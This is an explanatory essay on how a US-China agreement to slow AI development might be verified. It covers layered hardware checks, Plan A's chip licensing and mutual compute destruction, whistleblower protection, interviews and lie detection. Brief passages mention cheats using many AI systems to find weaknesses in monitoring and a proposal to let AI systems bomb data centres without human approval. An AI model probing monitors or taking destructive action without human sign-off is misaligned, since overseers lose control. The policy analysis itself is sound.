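# Can AI-assisted monitoring and lie detection build trust between AI labs under an international treaty?

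## What a treaty on AI development would have to check

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreed rule. For decades, nuclear states have verified arms control agreements by counting each other's missiles, visiting each other's bases and listening for underground tests. Nothing like this exists yet for artificial intelligence. A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Each company worries about falling behind, as do both governments. Some leaders of the American companies now say that development may need to slow down. Much of the public seems to agree. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast.

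If the two countries ever agreed on limits, each would want evidence that the other was keeping them, and AI inspectors and lie detection might help supply it. An AI inspector is an AI system that checks code, logs or other records for signs of a violation and reports only its finding, so it might be able to examine material that a rival would never show to a human. Lie detection, which means judging from a person's body, voice, face or words whether they are lying, might test what a lab's staff say about their work. How useful each would be depends on what the treaty forbids and why a promise isn't enough.

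### Why a promise is not enough

In this example, two rivals, A and B, can each slow their AI work or keep racing. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to slow doesn't change these numbers. Even if A believes it completely, A still does better by racing, and B knows that.

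Inspection lowers the expected value of cheating. Suppose A and B agree to slow, and each will resume racing immediately if it catches the other racing. A secret racer then gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught. If inspection catches a share *d* of violations, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 for honest slowing once *d* exceeds one third. That threshold is low only because of the values chosen. If an undetected head start is worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9*d*, so inspection has to catch more than seven violations in nine. Anyone who thinks that the first to build a vastly more capable AI wins everything should therefore want a very high detection rate. Violations also have to be detected in time. If A learns of one a year late, B may keep much of its lead.

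Some people would dispute the value of 4 for winning the race. If racing alone carries a serious chance of losing control of the system, winning may be worth less than a shared slowdown, say 2. A now prefers to slow as long as B does, so the only obstacle is that A can't be sure B will. With these numbers, slowing is the better bet whenever A thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow too. Wagman (2026) argues similarly in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only for a side with enough confidence that its rival is also restrained.

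Leaders' public statements fit the first table better. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The real parties are also less evenly matched than A and B, and a slowdown that preserves the gap is worth less to whoever is behind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pairs his call for slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to weigh the competitive consequences of such a proposal along with its safety benefits.

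### From "slow down" to claims that someone can check

An inspector can't look for slowness. A treaty would have to break it into narrower claims, and four obvious candidates are:

- no training run above a set size;
- no restricted research, meaning research that the agreement forbids, wherever it draws the line;
- no undeclared data centre;
- no forbidden use of declared chips.

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Draft Chinese export rules from October show how a government might write a limit using this measure. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that the draft would require a licence to export a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the level Colville gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model would also need a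 licence if it had two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. These rules cover exports, but a treaty could borrow the first two measures. The leaderboard test would suit a treaty badly, because a lab could cross that line if its competitors got worse.

Restricted research is much harder to check for than a large training run, which needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. The research may need only a few people and some modest experiments, and the treaty would first have to define which research it forbids.

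The fourth claim is about what chips do after their owner has reported them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples: that certain chips only run finished models (inference) and do no training, that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses the agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat. Its engineers do have a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips, but they admit that companies and governments have not yet told them which claims matter most.

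These claims depend on each other. A cap on the size of training runs achieves little if signatories can train at sites that aren't on the list.

### Declared sites and covert projects

A declared site is a data centre or laboratory that its owner has reported to the inspectors and opened to monitoring. The inspectors know where it is and how many chips it holds, and they can attach meters. The owner can show what work the chips did and when. An honest owner will want this evidence to be good, and an owner who suddenly refuses access gives the inspectors reason for suspicion.

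A covert project is AI work that breaks the treaty and that its owner hides from the inspectors. An honest state has to prove that it has no such project. It can open any building the inspectors name, but it can't produce a document showing that no other building exists. The inspectors can also search with satellites and intercepted signals (a state's own intelligence tools, which arms controllers call national technical means). If they find nothing, it could mean either that there is no project or that someone has hidden it well.

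The search for computing power would also have to extend beyond the rival's borders. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips. Those shares may turn out lower because the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026. Still, a complete and accurate list of data centres in China would leave out a good part of the computing power Chinese firms can use.

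### Three rates

Any test for violations or lies, whether it uses satellites or an AI inspector, can miss real ones and raise false alarms. The detection rate is the share of violations or lies that the test flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant parties or truthful people that it flags. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested cases that are violations or lies.

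An anti-theft gate at a shop door shows how the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of thieves together determine how often an alarm is right. Suppose 1,000 customers leave in a day and 10 of them have stolen something. The gate beeps at 9 of the 10 thieves, a detection rate of 90%. It also beeps at 5% of the honest customers, about 50 people, because a cashier forgot to remove a tag. Only 9 of the roughly 59 beeps, or about 15%, are for thieves. If half the customers stole, roughly 95% of the same gate's beeps would be for thieves.

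The same reasoning applies when a search finds nothing, which matters for covert projects. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret project, and it carries out a search that would find such a project half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance drops to about 11%. A second search of equal quality that also finds nothing lowers it to about 6%, provided the two searches don't share blind spots. Further searches can lower it more, but never to zero. The 20% starting figure is itself uncertain, because nobody has a record of past AI treaties from which to work out how often states cheat on them.

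A false alarm between states can do far more harm than one at the shop, which embarrasses a customer. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Feng (2026) relays a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An American analyst had used a chatbot to combine intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was getting ready when a closer review exposed the mistake.

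### Confidence in a rule, trust in a rival

People who write about verification often confuse confidence in compliance with trust. Confidence in compliance is a judgement that a rule was followed, for example that certain chips ran only what the treaty allows this month. Trust is a judgement that the rival would keep its word even where nobody could check. A government could be almost certain that the rival's declared chips are running only what the treaty allows, and equally certain that the rival would cheat as soon as the meters broke.

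Amodo's engineers write that verification would let the two countries pace AI without naively trusting one another, but they also call the nuclear version of it "trust-building". Both may be true, but the second is a much bigger claim, since it says that inspection changes how rivals regard each other. Wagman holds that a pact needs no trust at all. The payoff table supports her up to a point, because it doesn't include trust, and a high enough detection rate makes honesty the better choice even for players who despise each other. Where the detection rate is low or unknown, something else has to make up for the shortfall in detection, which may be large for covert projects.

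### Companies in between

So far, A and B could have been either labs or states, but treaties bind states, and labs are companies. Suppose OpenAI follows every rule and DeepSeek wants confirmation. OpenAI has to satisfy the US government, which has to satisfy the Chinese government, which then has to pass the assurance on to DeepSeek. A government that can't see what its own labs are doing can give little assurance about them.

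Neither government currently has much visibility into AI development. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, although British developers released only one notable model last year, compared with 59 from American developers.

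Beijing has far more authority over its companies, though Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as split among several ministries and agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian text that closely tracks theirs, adds that many of China's best technical experts work in private institutes with no power to demand a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, as Zhao told The Indian Express, but the rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public. They might not cover a model that a lab kept for its own use, which is the kind a treaty would most need to check. The rules also don't give an outside evaluator a continuing place inside a lab during training, which Amodei has proposed for American labs.

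### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The industry has asked for help with verification. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

US officials proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI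 in general, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Lonergan notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI work. She classes them as confidence-building measures, the Cold War term for voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. "Confidence" here has a looser meaning than confidence that a rival is complying with a rule, since there is no rule yet.

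On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, contains no specific limits on military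 systems.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to imagine an inspection that could verify human control, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds looks, on paper, much like one who weighs each recommendation. Unwritten understandings also tend to break down over time. China's Commerce Ministry already says that the November chip rules violate what the two presidents agreed on trade.

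By early December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes growing contact between the US and Chinese militaries, including November talks on crisis communication and unsafe encounters. The two countries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which is far more modest than a treaty on AI. Progress had been slow because officials within the US administration disagreed.

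## The view that layers of checks can replace trust

Some supporters of an AI treaty call the deal they want "trustless". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the most detailed proposal of this kind, the word means a deal worth signing even for a government that expects its rival to cheat as hard as it can. Each side only has to think that cheating would probably be detected in time to respond. No single check has to guarantee this, because a cheating government would have to evade all of them. For example, an engineer might report a hidden data centre that satellites missed.

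Chips are the main reason to hope this could work for AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, lists several things inspectors could check now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, how much of it goes to training and how much to running finished models, and roughly where the chips are. Algorithms are much harder to track, since one can fit on a memory stick.

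### Six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how such checks might fit together. Baker and Kulp work at RAND, an American research institute, and they released this as a working paper before formal peer review. It covers only large-scale AI work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. For work of that size, inspectors have four jobs:

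- confirm that declared models, and the outputs of those models, came about in the way the owner claims;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the treaty requires;
- account for everything that known data centres did;
- make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each layer is a set of similar methods and, once fully built, could do all four jobs without the others.

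| Layer | What it would see | How ready Baker and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip ran | Some versions are already common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
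| Analog sensors | Physical signs of work, such as power use | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain and someone has to make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know and are willing to report | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what people say | Simple and with precedents, with unclear effectiveness |
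| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted signals turn up | Has precedents and may need no cooperation, but effectiveness is unclear and third parties can't easily check the findings |

The layers that states could set up soonest are also the hardest to evaluate for effectiveness. Security features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get round all three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. The sensor layer, for example, relies partly on rerunning samples of a declared computation to see whether the results match. Engineers still have to develop tests for code and data designed to fool the rerun.

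*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record a digital fingerprint of all data that passed, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions, including how soon manufacturers could produce taps that can handle enough traffic.

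In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judged the tools still not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but he argues that a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. If he is right, immature hardware makes a treaty more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

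### What redundancy buys

Suppose each of three layers catches half of all violations. If they fail independently, the chance that a violation gets past all three is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so together they catch 87.5%. Six such layers would miss one violation in 64. In the earlier example where an undetected head start was worth 10, inspection had to catch more than seven violations in nine, or about 78%, for honesty to be the better choice. The three layers together exceed that threshold, although each alone falls well short of it.

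Now suppose the three layers always fail for the same reason. Any violation that gets past one then gets past them all, so three layers miss half of violations, just as one does.

Real layers would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cheat has found one trick that defeats every layer, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. Three layers then miss 10% plus an eighth of the remaining 90%, or about 21%, so the detection rate is 79%, barely above the threshold. Six layers still miss about 11%, and no number of layers can bring the misses below 10%. With six layers in place, it makes more sense to look for the shared weakness than to add a seventh.

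Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which seems slightly overstated. Network taps and analog sensors both need a trusted set of computers to analyse what they collect, so a rival who corrupted the design of those computers might make both layers unreliable. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation. A state that can frighten its engineers out of reporting can also coach them for an interview.

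Baker and colleagues note that a careful cheat would exploit whichever of the four jobs the inspectors do worst. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 40% of hidden data centres, a cheat would do better to build a hidden data centre. Another sensor at the declared sites wouldn't raise the 40% chance of catching it. A cheat could also combine the gains from several small violations, each within a different check's margin of error.

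False alarms accumulate too. If each layer wrongly flags 5% of compliant parties, three independent layers wrongly flag about 14% and six flag about 26%. Inspectors could act only when at least two of the three layers raise an alarm, which would cut the false-alarm rate to below 1%. But the detection rate would drop to 50%, the same as for one layer alone. It might be better to treat a single alarm as a reason to investigate further, if there is time.

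### Which agreements could be verified

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a longer study in the same month as the RAND paper. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach three main findings:

- States could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Some need only existing hardware, while rules on what data centres do could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.
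- Other agreements face a mixture of technical and political barriers, above all detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.
- Research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk.

Harack and colleagues' ratings vary widely by type of agreement. States could already verify that they had pooled money or chips for a shared project. They could also verify transfers of knowledge or chips, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules on data-centre computing, which a slowdown would need, are rated unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious work. A system for detecting and responding to computing emergencies is rated unverifiable today and "maybe" verifiable after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the rating is "very limited" today and "limited" after five years.

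In one scheme for data centres, engineers would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware at each site. The two sides would also build a separate data centre, which both would inspect from top to bottom. Computers there would examine secret material and release only the result.

These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assume that militaries and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover too. Their scheme therefore has to cover small data centres, which the RAND paper mostly leaves aside. Favourable ratings under these assumptions are encouraging, but they are forecasts about equipment that nobody had built at the scale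 a treaty would need.

Harack and colleagues have less faith in national intelligence than Baker and colleagues do. They argue that a state can see from outside that its rival has built a data centre or a power plant, but can't reliably learn what the computers inside are doing. The two groups otherwise largely agree, but their agreement is less reassuring than it might be because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, helped write both studies.

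Weapons are the clearest exception to the optimism about layered checks. They move around, militaries use them for secret purposes, and no army wants a rival's inspectors looking inside them. Yet the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, on human control of military AI, is close to what Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify.

### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, the AI Futures Project tries to work out a whole deal in detail. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The plan is a story told year by year, in which the US and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it on 9 July, they wrote that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They call the plan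 a recommendation and not a prediction.

Plan A starts with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order the factories to sell only to licensed buyers and send inspectors to check. Those buyers would need permission to resell, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Sales records would help to find chips already in use. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author wrote some of Plan A, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

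Both countries would then move the chips they had found into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors would check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten says this equipment would take one to two years to prepare, less than the Oxford estimate. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a July interview with him. He thinks monitoring might then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

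Companies would also have to make their AI research public. Roughly speaking, everyone could see what one company's researchers could see, such as training code or designs for a new model, and could run the same experiments. The models' internal numbers and customers' data would stay protected. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argues that this would make many rules almost trivial to check. Competitors' researchers would be watching, and they have the expertise to notice a violation and a reason to report it.

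When METR prepared a report on the risks of AI at several companies, it had to send each company specific questions, and lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the METR researcher compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about any unlocked doors. Full openness would avoid the problem, but companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the US would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher thinks governments are more likely to settle for outside auditors.

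If all this fails, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would build new data centres in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side could also hold switches that shut down the other's chips. A country that caught its rival cheating could then destroy the rival's computing power without attacking its territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier argued that states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival that tried. Under Plan A, both countries would agree to make such sabotage easier.

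Several critics think the plan's politics are much weaker than its engineering. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that data centres that are easy to destroy don't necessarily make anyone safer. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has plenty of detail about seeing and destroying computing power but almost none about how the parties would make decisions. This is a serious gap, since inspectors can only check compliance with a rule the parties have agreed on.

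The AI Futures Project has since suggested a more modest first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. He argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

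### If the deal collapsed

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make the collapse of a deal far more dangerous. Plan A halts software progress in about 2030, just short of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems write better AI software, which then writes better software still. But it lets the world keep building chips, and if the deal failed, all the extra chips would be available to speed up the explosion.

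Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimates to calculate how much faster a later intelligence explosion would be. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. An explosion in 2033, after two tenfold increases, would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. One in 2040, after four, would be about 600 times faster. Progress that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and roughly fifteen hours in 2040.

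Under Plan A, companies could research new techniques but would have to publish them, and an international body would ban those it considered too dangerous to use. These bans would make breaking the deal more dangerous, because a country that did so could start using all the banned techniques at once.

A fast breakout would weaken the main argument for layered checks, which is that they would expose cheating in time to respond. An alarm that takes three days is quick enough if the breakout takes a year, but useless if it takes fifteen hours. A cheating party might also copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, which might cause several of the hardware layers to fail together.

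Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat even if detection were perfect. Nuclear deterrence works if neither side ever fires, but Plan A requires a country that catches its rival cheating to destroy the rival's data centres, knowing that it will probably lose its own in return. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In the plan's scenario for 2040, it has a little over half as much computing power as the US, but it would have only a tenth as much if both countries lost everything except the older chips they had kept in storage.

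How bad this is depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. If an intelligence explosion is coming and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little to the danger. If there would otherwise have been no explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra chips could make matters much worse. Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, which is the reverse of Plan A. Governments could build more chips later, but would find it very hard to scrap chips that their economies had come to depend on. The drawback is that software leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware does.

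The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before it published, because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. Its answer is mutual destruction of computing power. According to the July interview summary, Kokotajlo argues that progress under the deal should be reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, the computing power added since it began is destroyed. While the deal holds, the extra chips also guard against cheating, because a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects that had vastly more. Davidson accepts that adding chips is probably a safer way to improve AI than changing the software, since developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read.

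That reply shows how the extra computing power could be removed, but not that a president would give the order within hours when it would do enormous harm to the president's own country. Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A overall, suggests that one fix might be to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of any country they catch cheating, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could lead to the destruction of a compliant country's data centres before anyone had checked the alarm.

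## The view that people must be questioned, and better lie detectors would help

Layered checks rely heavily on chips, but forbidden research may need so few of them that it leaves almost no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the new methods behind the prominent models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

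Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. His paper builds on a draft treaty he and his colleagues published the previous November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. A team could therefore have come up with around half of those methods without exceeding that limit.

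People in the industry say that many ideas that work in small experiments on a few chips fail on a large cluster, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs more computing power, which is easier to detect. Until then, the best evidence is what the researchers know.

There aren't many of these researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the wider group whose work might matter numbers in the tens of thousands. Inspectors could see each of the 5,000 once a year by holding about 20 interviews every working day, which two governments could easily manage. Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Anyone who carried on would presumably be among the most determined and the least willing to talk.

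The case for questioning people gets weaker as AI systems take over the research. Scher accepts that AI systems may be doing much or all of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be involved, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. But a technician who replaces cooling pumps may not know what the chips are being used for.

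### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, grouped by target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants, lie detection, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that might do restricted research | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, signed attestations, advance registration of research plans |
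| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training methods, monitoring what people use models for |
| The spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and the methods behind them, out of more hands |

Some of these measures aren't verification in the usual sense. For example, world leaders could publicly declare that taking part in a secret AI project is a serious offence, even for someone following orders. As a precedent, Scher cites the CIA director's 1973 order that all employees report any activities outside the agency's charter.

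He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and automated checks such as AI code review to work best at declared organisations. He lists lie detection seventh out of eight in its group. He says he sorted each group by priority, but this one is nearly alphabetical after the first entry, so the ranking may not mean much.

### Protecting whistleblowers from their own government

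Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants can stay anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation.

This model would need changes. The SEC pays rewards out of fines, but a state caught running a secret AI project may never pay a fine, so the money would have to come from somewhere else. An SEC informant can turn to American courts for protection from an American company, but a researcher who exposes a government project needs protection from the government that runs the courts.

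The draft treaty would require every signatory to ban retaliation against whistleblowers, their families and close associates, and non-disclosure agreements couldn't stop anyone from reporting a violation. Signatories would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. A 1949 law let the US admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had expertise in weapons or other high technology. The Chinese government would surely notice that both laws were ways for the US to acquire a rival's experts. The draft makes cash rewards optional because a state might see them as paying its citizens to defect.

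None of this helps someone who can't reach the inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) raises the possibility that a determined state would physically or digitally block its employees from contacting them. To get around this, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a building near their workplace that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that an observer couldn't tell who had talked.

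Inside the building, employees could read what their employer had declared about their work and tell the inspectors if it was false. Each side would have a representative in the room, but neither could see the screen. An employee might expose a violation without knowing about it, because the declaration might not match the work they had done. To discourage false allegations, inspectors could pay only for claims they had confirmed independently. Baker and colleagues admit that a small, loyal team might still evade these checks.

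### Interviews and signatures

Unlike whistleblowers, who reveal a violation on purpose, people in interviews may reveal one by accident, for instance by contradicting a colleague. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, because neither needs new technology. Inspectors can also use interviews to check claims too vague for any sensor to test, such as a lab's claim that it is keeping a loosely worded safety commitment.

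Under the draft treaty, the US and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The treaty body could also track where these researchers work. If a leading expert on training methods quits a lab and has no visible new job, inspectors would have good reason to ask for an interview. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

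Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions of each declared organisation regularly sign attestations that no restricted research is going on or planned. American law already makes chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' accounts every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements.

Because signing a false statement is a crime, a company can hide restricted research only if several people either stay ignorant of it or break the law. The signatures don't detect anything themselves, but they might deter a law-abiding company whose managers are tempted to bend the rules. Scher concedes that they wouldn't stop a highly competent adversary. If a government ordered the research, its own prosecutors would be responsible for punishing the false signatures.

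### Where lie detection would come in

The value of interviews and attestations depends on how well inspectors can tell whether people are lying. Scher therefore proposes that governments sponsor research into lie detection. Inspectors would use it as extra screening when they talk to high-risk researchers, and to public officials who would probably know about a covert project. He argues that better lie detection would make interviews, meetings and public statements more credible, and that even a weak or unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already require polygraph tests for all their staff, although, as he notes, scientists haven't established that these tests are reliable for screening.

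The gain in credibility could matter a great deal to an honest state, which has no way to document that it has no hidden data centre. About the best evidence it could offer is a denial from the minister who would have approved one, backed by a lie detector test that both sides trust. But a minister who hasn't been told about a hidden data centre isn't lying when they deny it exists. A government that expected its ministers to be tested could avoid telling them.

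Whether a weak test is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose that 10 of the 5,000 researchers know about a secret project and deny it, and that a test flags 60% of liars and 20% of truthful people. It would flag 6 of the 10 liars and 998 of the 4,990 truthful researchers. A flagged researcher would have about a 0.6% chance of lying, compared with 0.2% before the test. If a flag leads to a second conversation and a look at some work records, inspectors would do about 1,000 follow-ups to get another chance with six people who know the secret, which could well be worth the effort. If flagged researchers lose their security clearances or get a visit from the secret police, the test would seriously harm 998 people who told the truth.

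Larsen (2026), another supporter of a slowdown, also sees a possible role for lie detectors. *Plan A*, his follow-up post to the scenario of that name, describes an alternative in which governments halt all frontier AI progress for at least a few years. The conditions for resuming depend on the version of the plan. His examples are progress in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), lie detectors, human uploads (minds copied onto computers) and enhanced human intelligence. He doesn't specify whether the detectors would be for people or for AI models. If he means people, one possible reason is that rivals could restart more safely if they could believe each other's assurances.

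### The risk of abuse

Baker and colleagues agree that more reliable lie detection could make interviews more robust, but they decline to recommend developing it, given its potential for abuse. They don't elaborate, but they may be worried that a test that can detect lies about undeclared data centres would work just as well for finding out whether someone has ever criticised the president.

Officials in both countries have already shown interest in the second sort of question. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked senior employees, in interviews and polygraph tests, whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. In 2022 a state research institute in Hefei announced software that used facial expressions and brain waves to judge how receptive Communist Party members were to political education. The institute soon took the announcement down.

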